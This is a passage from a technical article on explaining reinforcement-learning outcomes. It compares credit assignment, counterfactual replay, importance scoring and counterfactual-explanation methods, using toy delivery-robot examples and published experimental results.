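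The shares also depend on how we divide the run into contributors. If a failure needs two mistakes and the baseline makes neither, each mistake gets half the blame. If the log records the second mistake as two separate steps, both of them necessary, the first mistake's share falls to a third, although the run is the same. Leaving out a contributor can distort the shares even more. In Sharma's test, a method that could change only the agent's actions assigned the agent responsibility for all $114,383 lost in episodes where faulty messages were the cause.

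One reply is that we sometimes need to divide a loss. If two companies' agents jointly cause a loss of $10,000, the payments have to add up to $10,000, and symmetry is a sensible rule for setting them. But an engineer choosing a repair needs to know that when both steps had to go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, and they can't learn that from the value of 0.455. Sharma instead searched for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removes the loss. This search also found the planted causes in every episode, with less computation than Shapley values, and the engineer can use its result to decide what to fix.

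## How explaining an outcome differs from temporal credit assignment

An engineer who learns that crossing the bridge broke the parcel may want to train the robot to stay off bridges. In the one-bridge example, that would lower the robot's average return, because crossing the bridge returns 7 on average and taking the path returns 6.

When people who train policies talk about giving actions credit for outcomes, they usually mean temporal credit assignment, which is easy to confuse with explaining an outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a limited amount of experience. Its purpose is to improve the policy, and a score can do that even if it is wrong about the action's influence in every individual run.

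### How training assigns credit

Temporal-difference learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate of each state's value. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an estimate. Suppose a delivery takes 100 steps, the only reward comes at the end, and all estimates start at zero. The first run changes only the estimate for the last state before the reward, the second run also changes the one before that, and the first state's estimate doesn't change until about the hundredth run. Updating from several steps at once speeds this up.

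Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. After a run, they adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the action more likely. The difference on the left estimates the action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, from a single run.

Suppose the delivery robot currently crosses half the time, so the value of the starting state is 6.5. A safe crossing scores 10 − 6.5 = 3.5, and a crossing that breaks the parcel scores −5 − 6.5 = −11.5. Training on the recorded run, in which the parcel broke, therefore makes crossing less likely. But four crossings in five are safe, and the average score is 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.2 × 11.5 = 0.5, which is the true advantage of crossing. Training finds the right policy only by averaging over many runs, and it needs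 more runs when luck affects the return more.

*Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) interprets the advantage as a measure of blame, because it compares the result of an action with what would normally happen. Here "normally" means on average under the current policy, before anyone knows whether there is ice. By this measure, crossing gets a credit of 0.5, even on the morning when it broke the parcel.

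### Credit in hindsight

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed methods that also use what happened later in the run. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, based credit on how likely a decision was to have led to the observed outcome. Their method trains a network to guess, from the current state and a later one, which action the policy took in between. This gives a hindsight probability $h(a \mid s_t, s_k)$. The credit that action $a$ receives for a later reward $r_k$ is then

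$$\frac{h(a \mid s_t, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s_t)}\; r_k$$

ignoring the discount. A ratio above 1 means that the action makes the later state more likely. If it has no influence on reaching rewarded states, the ratio is 1 and, as *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the method doesn't change the action's probability.

A parcel breaks only when the robot crosses, so the hindsight probability of crossing given a broken parcel is 1. Dividing this by 0.5, the policy's probability of crossing, gives a ratio of 2. Crossing gets 2 × (−5) = −10 in runs with a broken parcel, 2 × 10 = 20 in runs with a safe crossing, and 0 in runs along the path. These three kinds of run have probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so the average is −1 + 8 + 0 = 7, the Q-value of crossing.

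In 2023 Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, built on this method with contribution analysis, or COCOA. It typically asks how much an action changes the probability of the reward itself:

$$\left(\frac{P(r \mid s_t, a)}{P(r \mid s_t)} - 1\right) r$$

For crossing, the bracketed term is 1 when the reward is −5 or 10 and −1 when it is 6, a reward that crossing never produces. The average is −0.5 + 4 − 3 = 0.5, which is the advantage of crossing.

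Both methods compare frequencies across runs, despite the word "hindsight". The ratio of 2 means that parcels break twice as often when the robot crosses as they do overall. It describes what crossing tends to do, so it would be the same even if a falling branch had broken this particular parcel.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to a claim about one run. Its method subtracts a baseline that takes the run's luck into account:

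$$G_t - \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s_t, \Phi_t\,]$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is a learned summary of the rest of the run that must contain no information about which action the policy took. Suppose the log records the weather whichever way the robot goes, and the summary is whether there was ice. The average return is 0.5 on icy days and 8 on dry ones, so crossing scores −5 − 0.5 = −5.5 on an icy day and 10 − 8 = 2 on a dry one. These scores still average 0.5, but the variance of the policy update falls by half.

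| Score for crossing | Icy run | Dry run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return minus the value of the state | −11.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Return minus a baseline that knows about the ice | −5.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Return minus what the path would have returned | −11 | 4 | 1 |

Replaying the icy morning with the robot's choice redrawn from its policy would also give −5.5. The two values agree because ice is the only source of luck here and the summary captures it completely. In general, a learned summary may not capture all the luck, so the two values can differ.

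### Why crossing was both the right choice and the cause

The last row of the table repeats the figures from replaying the run. Crossing was a but-for cause of the damage and lowered the return by 11 that morning, but it raises the return by 1 on average, so a robot that can't detect ice should cross.

The robot had to choose before it could know about the ice, whereas the investigator works after the accident. If the robot could detect the ice in time, it could cross the bridge on dry days and take the path on icy ones, for an average return of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The accident is therefore a reason to install a sensor, which would raise the average return by 2.2 per delivery, rather than to make the robot avoid the bridge. An engineer who looked only at the average returns, 7 for the bridge and 6 for the path, would have no reason to think of the sensor.

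Training usually compares an action with the policy's current behavior, because the aim is to improve on it. As the robot learns to cross every time, the value of the starting state rises to 7, the advantage of crossing falls to zero and its hindsight ratio falls to 1. Crossing then gets no credit or blame on average, although it is still a but-for cause of every broken parcel. To explain the accident, we have to compare crossing with an alternative that the policy no longer chooses.

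Allowing every possible alternative again makes almost everything a cause. Corcoll and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the actual effect with the average effect of the available actions, so an agent standing idle beside a box gets no credit for the box staying still.

Q-values and advantages, like total effects, also include how the policy responds to the changed action. With two bridges, the robot earns 7 on average whether it crosses the first or skips it and crosses the second. The advantage of crossing the first is therefore zero, which gives no reason to change that step in training, even though the step caused the damage under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. An action's credit can also change when only later behaviour changes. In an example from Pignatelli and colleagues, picking up a key is worth nothing if the policy never goes on to open the door. They also describe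 a task in which the first move determines the result, so every later action is optimal but contributes nothing.

Finally, what counts as an error differs between the two tasks. In training, we can subtract from the return any number that doesn't depend on the action, and the average update stays the same. If we subtract 0 instead of 6.5, the broken parcel scores −5 instead of −11.5, and the robot still learns to cross. An investigator can't use the two scores interchangeably. Conversely, a correct explanation of each accident can be bad training material. Crossing is a but-for cause in every run where the parcel broke, so an engineer who trained the robot only on those runs would teach it to take the path.

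According to Pignatelli and colleagues, a measure of credit has to be informative and easy to learn. Causal influence is informative and stays valid when the task changes, but it is hard to learn from experience. Q-values are easier to learn because they only record which actions go with which returns. A simulator that can replay runs makes causal influence much easier to measure, and two methods from 2026 use replay during training.

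### Shapley values as training rewards

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, by Mingxuan Li, Kai-Zhan Lee and Elias Bareinboim, treats the actions of a run as contributors. The method replays the run with some of them replaced by a baseline policy's choices, and divides the change in return among them using Shapley values. These values then take the place of the environment's rewards in PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The paper sets four criteria for causal credit:

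1. Admissibility: an action that did not affect the outcome gets zero.
2. Power: an action that did affect it gets something other than zero.
3. Normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives are more probable under the baseline policy gets more credit.
4. Effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

Li and colleagues give a proof that their values meet all four, but the argument for the second has a gap. Suppose a policy flips a light switch twice and the baseline policy never touches it. The light ends up off under both policies. Removing just one of the flips would have left it on, so each flip was a but-for cause of its being off. Yet each flip's Shapley value is zero, because its contribution is −1 in one order and +1 in the other. The proof shows that some term in the sum is nonzero, but it doesn't rule out the terms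 canceling.

To show why the criteria matter, Li and colleagues use a small task that separates skill from luck. The first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does. A good method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch, and should give the first action more credit in a successful skill run than in a luck run. Of the methods they compared, only theirs did both. The ordinary advantage also gave the last action no credit on the luck branch, but it did not distinguish between choosing the skill branch and choosing the luck branch.

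Even that zero is not guaranteed for a single run. The method assumes that each state-action pair has its own independent noise, so a replay reuses the recorded chance events only while it stays in the recorded states and takes the recorded actions. If the environment draws the lucky reward after the last action, changing that action means drawing the reward again. Under the random policy in the example, the last action then gets a credit of about 0.19 after a win and −0.19 after a loss. These credits cancel in training, but the 0.19 is wrong as an explanation of one lucky win.

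In the training version of the task, runs last 100 steps, the luck branch gives its reward early, and random noise affects every reward. Without the noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, three times the largest reward, the new method succeeded more often than all the others, and ordinary PPO failed. The original hindsight method failed even without noise, because both branches end in the same observation, which therefore contains no information about which branch the agent took.

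Another test used a combination lock, a chain of 5 to 25 positions. At each position, the correct action moves the agent forward without reward, while a shortcut ends the run with a small immediate reward. Only an unbroken series of correct actions gives the full reward of 1, which is at least twice the reward for any shortcut. Every method started with one successful run in memory, so the task tested whether the method could learn from a known success.

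All the older methods had failed by the time chains reached 15 positions. The new one kept working on longer chains, although its success rate fell on the longest. The number of runs it needed hardly grew with length. It needed both the Shapley values and a memory that replays the parts of runs where those values are largest. It used 16 simulated replays for each real run, so it needed fewer real runs but not less simulation in total. All of these tasks are tiny, and the method works only where developers can reset the environment.

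### The same run with a different baseline

The paper's most useful experiment for explaining outcomes involves no training. In DoorKey, an agent in a 5-by-5 grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Li and colleagues took one optimal 13-step run and calculated the Shapley value of each action against two baseline policies.

The first baseline picks actions at random. Credit is almost equal across the steps, since a mistake at any of them could have made the run fail. But it declines after the agent opens the door, because a random agent becomes increasingly likely to reach the goal by chance. The second baseline always heads for the goal by the shortest route and ignores walls. It would have made the same moves as the agent after the door, so those moves get almost no credit. The steps it could not have reproduced, which are picking up the key, opening the door and some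 of the moves in the first room, get equal credit.

The two sets of numbers are equally correct, but they use different baselines. Walking to the goal was an achievement compared with random behaviour, but not compared with a policy that already knows how to walk there. A developer who reports that the key mattered more than the last five moves therefore has to report the baseline too. Li and colleagues use the current policy as its own baseline during training. This would be a poor choice for explaining what a finished policy did, because if the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, resampling its actions changes nothing and every action gets zero credit.

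### Comparing runs that share their luck

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use replay only to supply the baseline that training subtracts from the return. From a state in a recorded run, their method generates alternative runs in which the policy chooses afresh but the environment's noise stays as it was. In a group of $m$ runs that includes the recorded one, run $j$ gets the score

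$$G^{(j)} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\ell \neq j} G^{(\ell)}$$

An older method uses the same formula but draws independent noise for each run, so chance events that affect every route, such as a storm, do not cancel out.

For training, the causal model behind the replay doesn't have to be the true one. Kim and colleagues prove that the average update is correct under any causal model that reproduces the transition probabilities, provided the replays are exact for that model. In the example of the two lifts, three such models gave the chance that the other lift would have been on time as 0, 0.5 and 1. An investigator has to find out which model is true, but someone training the robot could use any of the three, because the choice would affect only how noisy the updates are.

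Sharing luck doesn't always reduce that noise. Kim and colleagues guarantee an improvement over independent runs when luck that affects all actions alike is large compared with luck that affects actions differently. With groups of four runs, the standard deviation of the first kind must be about 3.8 times that of the second. For the single bridge, both are 3, so the guarantee does not apply. Sharing the ice makes updates noisier in any group of more than two runs. The path returns 6 in any weather, so there is nothing to cancel, and the replayed crossings all meet the same ice, while independent crossings would average over it.

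In the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where obstacles appear at random whatever the player does, policies trained with shared luck hit 3.3 percent of obstacles, compared with 7.3 percent for independent luck. When learned models rather than the real game generated the alternatives, the figures were 3.8 and 7.9 percent. Results with independent luck had a spread of about 14 percentage points across the 15 training runs, so a few failed runs may explain much of the difference.

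### Training an agent not to cause harm

A developer can also make the causal judgement part of the goal. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) gives an example in which a camper can light a fire at a safe site, for a reward of 10, or at an unsafe site that is easier to reach, for a reward of 20. The unsafe fire burns down the forest, which gives a reward of −100, but a pyromaniac will burn it down anyway. The total is therefore −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping, so an agent that maximises reward learns to burn down the forest.

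Herlau charges the agent for the fire only to the extent that it is to blame for one of the fire's actual causes. An older version of the Halpern-Pearl definition identifies the causes, and it counts the unsafe campfire as one by itself, as it did the lightning in the dry forest. The blame for a cause is

$$1 - \frac{T(s,a)}{T^{+}(s)}$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the expected time until that cause occurs after the agent's action, and $T^{+}(s)$ is the longest the agent could have delayed it. Using time avoids a trap. Because the run ends when the forest burns, an agent that starts the fire itself never sees the pyromaniac do so, and could appear to have prevented it.

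The trained agent chose the safe site and earned −90. Its estimated blame was 0.99 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. The calculation therefore works in one toy problem where the designer supplied the causal model. The two goals can also favor different actions, since the agent gives up 10 points of reward to avoid causing a fire that will happen anyway.

### Checking step-level credit by replay

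Developers of language-model agents now assign credit to individual steps, often without running the environment again. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), one family of methods scores each step by looking back from the known result, but this does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. Another family replaces a step with a default one and uses a language model to estimate how the run would have continued. The quantity this method estimates depends on both the default step and the model.

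Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested such scores against actual replays in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The study took 172 steps from 43 runs of a small language model. At each step, it restored the earlier part of the run, executed either the original action $a_t$ or one of four alternatives $a_{t,k}$, and let the model continue. The effect of the step is

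$$p_t(a_t) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_t(a_{t,k})$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the task succeeds after the action. With 16 continuations for each action, and the whole procedure carried out twice with different random seeds, this took 27,520 continuations.

Zhang first checked whether the two sets of replays agreed. The Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the effects, was 0.74, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the steps, was 0.33. Going from one continuation to 16 had raised the Pearson correlation from 0.24 but the Spearman correlation by only 0.09. Agreement on order was better within single runs, with a median correlation of 0.60 in the 29 runs where Zhang could calculate it. Still, only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set were clearly different from zero. Ranking the steps of a run by replaying each a few times may give a different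 order if the replays are repeated.

Zhang then compared two kinds of credit score with an earlier, smaller set of replays. Scores from a larger language model acting as a judge had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with the measured effects, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Scores based on hindsight had a correlation of 0.02, which Zhang could not distinguish from zero.

A score might still help to rescue a failed run by showing where to intervene. For 30 failures, Zhang used each score to choose one of four steps, picked the most successful alternative action at that step using one set of replays, and measured its success on a second set. At the steps with the lowest hindsight scores, the alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action. This gain was only 3.3 points larger than the gain from the same procedure at randomly chosen steps,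 with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so most of it may have come from trying several alternatives rather than from finding the right step.

The study covered only 30 failures and one model, so it can't rule out that the scores are useful. A short training test was also inconclusive. Both models in the test solved 77 of 128 tasks before training. After six updates, the model trained with hindsight information solved 70, and the one trained without it solved 72.

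## Finding the decisive moments in a run and the changes that would have altered it

A drive or a video game can last thousands of steps, far too many to replay with every possible change. To narrow the search with less computation, some methods score each moment by how much the choice of action matters there, while others look for a slightly different run that would have ended well.

### Gaps between Q-values

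The simplest score uses Q-values, which many training methods estimate anyway. It measures a state's importance by the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, uses this gap to select moments for a video summary of a policy's behaviour.

A decision with a large gap need not have influenced the outcome. At every step on a bridge, the delivery robot could drive over the edge. If it would lose 100 points by doing so, all of those steps have large gaps, even if the policy never drives over the edge. The gap can also be small at a choice that determined the outcome. With one bridge, the gap is only 1, yet on the icy morning taking the path would have gained 11.

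In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tested several such scores on 247 crashes of a simulated car on a highway and 62 failures in a tomato-growing simulation. At the moments each score selected, they tried other actions at random while keeping the recorded chance events the same. The table shows the percentage of failures for which they found a change that prevented the failure.

| Moments at which they changed the action | Highway | Farm |
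|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in Q-values | 23 | 92 |
| Policy most certain of its choice | 15 | 90 |
| Policy least certain of its choice | 53 | 0 |

No score worked well in both tasks. On the farm, plants often died because the policy was confidently waiting too long to harvest them.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample alternative actions from the policy itself to avoid far-fetched ones. They resampled the action at each of 294 states reached by a language-model search agent, let the agent continue, and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The reward hardly varied at more than half of the states, but its standard deviation was above 0.4 at about 10 percent of them. For a reward of 0 or 1, a deviation that high means that at least a fifth of the resampled runs succeeded and at least a fifth failed.

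Redrawing actions takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues use the policy's uncertainty instead. They found that it was higher at the states that mattered. But uncertainty can be a poor guide to which actions caused a failure, since changing the least certain actions in the farm results prevented no failures. Redrawing can also miss mistakes, because it gives a score of zero to any mistake the policy always repeats.

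Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, also use gaps to rank whole runs. They multiply each gap by the state's value relative to the goal's value, then average over the run. They tested this on good and bad runs collected throughout training. In a spacecraft-landing game, the five runs with the largest average gaps alone had a mean reward of 117, and all lasted until the time limit. When the score included the value factor, the top five had a mean reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. In a task that involved swinging up a jointed arm, the two scores gave almost the same results.

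Clifford and colleagues then took the top run under each score, forced a different action at each step in turn, and let the policy continue. In the landing game, every alternative to the new score's top run earned less, while some alternatives to the top run by gaps alone earned more. However, a state's value is a prediction of reward, so a score that includes it will favour high-reward runs, which one could find by sorting the runs by reward. Clifford and colleagues also note that the ranking explains less about a fully trained policy, whose runs are nearly all equally good. They leave finding the critical states within a single run to future work.

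### Replacing decisions with a default action

Software testers often locate bugs by running many tests and checking which lines of code the program executes more often in failing tests than in passing ones. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, applied this technique, spectrum-based fault localization, to policies. They rank the states in which the policy makes decisions, as follows:

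1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a test for success, such as reaching a certain score.
2. Run the policy many times. When a run first reaches a state, decide at random whether the default action will replace the policy's choice there for the rest of the run.
3. For each state, count the successes and failures with the policy's choice and with the default.
4. Rank the states by how strongly the policy's choice is associated with success.

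Pouget and colleagues combine four formulas for the last step. One of them, with success taking the place of the software bug, is

$$\frac{n_{\text{policy and success}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{success}} \cdot n_{\text{policy}}}}$$

where each $n$ counts runs that visited the state. Suppose 100 runs did, of which 50 succeeded and 60 used the policy's choice. If 45 of those 60 succeeded, the score is 0.82. If only 30 did, as we would expect if the choice made no difference, it is 0.55.

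Because the method replaces decisions at random, it avoids the bias that can make ordinary logs misleading. But it averages over many runs, so it identifies decisions that tend to matter rather than the one that mattered in a particular crash.

To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's decisions only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy they had to keep to recover 90 percent of its reward, with the figures for a random ranking in brackets.

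| Task | Percentage of states | Percentage of steps |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 31 (65) | 22 (69) |
| Pong | 21 (79) | 42 (78) |
| Breakout | 10 (100) | 54 (99) |
| MiniGrid (finding a way through a wall) | 49 (99) | 76 (98) |
| Space Invaders | 30 (100) | 93 (100) |

The ranking clearly beats chance, but the percentage of states can understate how often the simplified policy relies on the original decisions. In Space Invaders, it needed them in only 30 percent of states but spent 93 percent of its steps in those states. In 13 of the 17 Atari games where the method recovered 90 percent of the reward, it had to keep the original decisions on more than 80 percent of steps. In six other games it never recovered that much, partly because the test runs had visited too few states.

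A high rank also doesn't mean that the policy made a mistake in that state. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a bad policy for CartPole and found that they chose the same action 80 percent of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states. The bad policy had learned most of the important decisions and differed mainly in the lower-ranked ones.

Ranking states one at a time can miss decisions that matter only in combination. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) therefore group states statistically and rank the groups, which they argue describes importance more accurately.

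Long runs present another difficulty, because chance events can gradually wash out an early action's effect. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) estimates how many steps before the outcome we can still detect an effect from outcomes alone:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

$n$ is the number of runs, $\Delta$ is the strength of the original difference, and $\eta$ is the fraction of it that survives each step. In a simulation with 1,000 runs per case, $\Delta^2 = 9$ and $\eta = 0.7$, the formula gives about 26 steps, and accuracy fell to chance at or before that distance. Doubling the runs would add only about two steps. Replaying one run with the same noise avoids this limit because chance events no longer hide the effect.

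### Blinding the policy where its choice makes no difference

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network to find the decisions that don't matter. At each step, this network, called the mask, sees the current state and either lets the policy act or replaces its action with a random one. Training minimises

$$\big|\,\eta(\text{masked policy}) - \eta(\text{original policy})\,\big|$$

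where $\eta$ is the expected total reward. A further condition makes the mask blind the policy at a minimum share of steps, since it could otherwise preserve the reward by never intervening. The importance of a state is the probability that the mask leaves the policy alone there. In Pong, the mask blinds the policy while the ball flies towards the opponent and lets it act when the ball approaches its own paddle.

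In ten games, blinding changed the expected reward by 5 percent on average and by 15 percent at most. Cheng and colleagues then did the opposite, forcing random actions during the stretch of each run that the mask rated most important. This changed the reward more than randomising the stretches chosen by three other methods, two of which used value estimates. The researchers suggest that value estimates do poorly because they tend to be similar for many consecutive states. The comparison somewhat favours the mask, because it learned importance from the effects of random actions.

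*RICE* (2024) simplifies the training by using ordinary PPO with a bonus for each step the mask blinds. It then resumes training the policy from the most important states, so that it trains more where its actions matter.

Masks are less suited to explaining failures. If a policy makes a terrible move at one step and a brilliant one at another, replacing both with random moves may leave the expected reward unchanged, so the mask can rate both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If a policy always fails at a task and random actions fail too, the mask can replace every action with a random one without changing the reward, so it can't show where the policy went wrong.

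### The best alternative run with a few changes

An importance score shows which moments in a run to examine, but not what the policy should have done in them. Counterfactual sequences supply those actions. The survey by Saulières covers only six works on such sequences.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the run with the best outcome among those that differ from the recorded run in at most $k$ actions. Their method needs the recorded run, the reward function, the transition probabilities and a Gumbel-max model, which turns the transition probabilities into replay probabilities $P_\tau$ for the recorded run.

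The algorithm works backwards from the end. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward obtainable from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left. If $a$ is the recorded action at that step, then

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\begin{cases} R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c) \\[4pt] \max_{a' \neq a}\big[R(s,a') + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a')\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\big] \end{cases}$$

The top line keeps the recorded action, and the bottom line uses one change to switch to the best alternative. Storing each value of $h$ avoids listing every possible action sequence. With 20 steps, 11 actions and up to three changes, there are about 1.16 million such sequences. If this example has five states, the algorithm needs on the order of 16,500 operations. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that its answer is optimal for the given model.

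They applied it to records of 73 patients who had received 10 to 20 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was symptom severity on a five-point scale, and the action was the session's theme. Allowing three changes improved the expected outcome by more than 3 percent for only a fifth of the patients. One patient's expected outcome improved by 9.5 percent, mainly from replacing some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, just as the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this recommendation sensible.

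Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists had chosen themes almost optimally, but their model may be too coarse to detect better choices. It describes each patient by a single number and learns about 55 combinations of severity and theme from at most 1,460 sessions. They also stress that the results depend on the Gumbel-max assumption.

The method keeps all actions except the $k$ changed ones as recorded, even if the policy would have responded differently. For the robot with two icy bridges, it would therefore count staying off the first bridge as enough, although the robot's policy would then cross the second. An engineer who wants the policy to follow the improved run may have to correct more decisions than the explanation lists.

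For actions that are amounts, such as insulin doses, the size of each change matters as well as the number of changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) train a new policy to earn more reward than the recorded run while keeping the total relative change in the actions small. In one example, slightly different doses over an hour raised the reward for controlling a simulated patient's blood glucose from 12.8 to 13.7.

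The method uses no causal model. Each new run starts from the recorded state, but chance events may differ, so crossing the bridge again would count as a better alternative to the original crossing, since most crossings are safe. The method is more reliable in simulators with little randomness.

### Searching for several ways to avoid a failure

One driver might prefer to avoid a crash by slowing down and another by changing lanes. *ACTER*, the method that Gajcin and Dusparic compared with the importance scores, offers several options. It needs a simulator that can repeat the recorded chance events, a definition of failure, and a number of past actions to reconsider, which was five on the highway and ten on the farm. Each alternative must avoid the failure under the recorded conditions. Among those that do, the method prefers alternatives that:

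- change few actions, and change them only slightly;
- change recent actions rather than early ones;
- would also avoid the failure under other chance events.

These goals can conflict, so ACTER uses the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II. It starts with slightly altered copies of the recorded actions, combines and mutates them over several generations, and keeps candidates that balance the goals in different ways.

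ACTER found ways to avoid 89 percent of the crashes and all of the farm failures, with an average of more than two alternatives for each. It outperformed the importance scores partly because it could change several actions, although on the highway it changed an average of only 1.5 of the five. Its highway alternatives also worked in 85 percent of cases when chance events differed, compared with 66 percent for changes at the largest Q-value gaps. For the farm, the paper describes ACTER's alternatives as the most robust, but its table gives every method a robustness score of 0. If the table is right, the changes saved the plants only in the recorded weather.

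Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, present EARL, a related software library that explains choices rather than outcomes. It finds a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently. One of its four methods does this by changing the policy's past actions. The researchers tested EARL on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, using 100 states with large Q-value gaps.

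All four methods produced an explanation for 99 percent of the states. The three that search the simulator took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth, a generative neural network, took less than a millisecond after many hours of training. However, 18 percent of the situations it generated were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for.

### A missed rescue and the cause of a failure

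Changing an action can prevent a failure even if the original action did not create the danger. Suppose a vehicle speeds up on a wet road at step 40 and crashes soon after step 60. The table gives made-up chances of avoiding the crash if a careful driver (the baseline) takes over after each action.

| Step | Policy's action | After the policy's action | After the baseline's action | After the best possible action |
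|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Speeds up | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 60 | Brakes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Speeding up cut the chance of a safe arrival by 0.75 compared with what the baseline driver would have done. At step 60, the policy braked when an expert swerve would probably have saved the vehicle, but it did no worse than the baseline driver, who would also have braked. The tests for actual cause don't distinguish between creating the danger, as speeding up did, and missing a chance to escape it, as braking did, unless we restrict the alternatives to what the baseline driver would do.

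ACTER favours recent changes, such as the one at step 60, so an engineer who relied on it might teach the policy to swerve when it would be better to teach it to slow down in the rain. Teaching the policy to swerve can still be useful, especially when another driver caused the danger.

*Apprentice* (2026), which trains agents to play video games, measures slack, the room for error that remains at a given step. From that step, the method takes the opposite of an expert's action several times in a row, then lets the expert take over. Slack is the largest number of such mistakes from which the expert can still recover. In our example, slack would probably drop after the vehicle speeds up, which would help locate the source of the danger. Low slack at a step shows that a mistake there would be fatal, but not that the policy made one.

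*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instead looks for the earliest error whose correction would have led to success, assuming that everything afterwards goes right. That assumption can put the blame on too early a step. If an agent makes a harmless slip at step 2 and a fatal one at step 9, this definition selects step 2 because it assumes that step 9 would go right once step 2 was corrected.

### Whether the explanations help people

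According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), early user studies mainly tested whether people could judge how good an agent was and whether to trust it. They did not test whether people could find the causes of an outcome. In one study, participants watched highlights of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. Highlights chosen by Q-value gaps helped them rank the agents correctly, but they could do this without knowing why any particular game was lost.

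Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people which method's highlights best matched their intuition about a simulated football game. Seventy-one percent chose StateMask when the agent played nearly optimally, and 59 percent chose it when the agent played less well. An explanation can match people's intuition and still be wrong, so this result doesn't show that the participants understood the agent better.

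To test understanding directly, Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people ten highway crashes with explanations, then asked them to diagnose nine new crashes without explanations. Half the participants had seen complete alternatives from ACTER, and the other half only which past action to change.

| | Complete alternative | Only the action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
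| Found a way to avoid the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Seeing the alternatives made no significant difference to either task, but it made people more confident that they understood the agent. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether knowing which action to change helped. Its participants were not experts, who might make better use of the alternatives.

Other kinds of explanation have done better. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants saw how the environment would have had to differ for the agent to take the action they wanted. These explanations significantly improved their ability to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. The task may have been easier, because participants had to find a feature of the environment rather than work out a new sequence of actions.

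*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for video clips of an agent by describing what they want to see, such as a car starting in one lane and ending in another. This tool helped participants with some knowledge of AI find faults in an agent better than a fixed summary did. They used it to form guesses about the agent's behaviour and then looked for clips that could disprove those guesses.

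## Tracing an outcome to what the policy observed

Suppose a replay shows that a vehicle crashed because it swerved. The engineer still doesn't know whether the policy reacted to a cyclist or to a shadow, and the two cases need different fixes.

To trace an outcome to what the policy observed, most methods change part of the observation and measure how much the policy's choice of action changes. This explains the action, but explaining an outcome such as a crash also requires working out what the changed action would have led to, and few methods do that.

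### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The simplest kind uses gradients. If $z_a$ is the score the network gives action $a$ before it turns scores into probabilities, the saliency of pixel $x_i$ is

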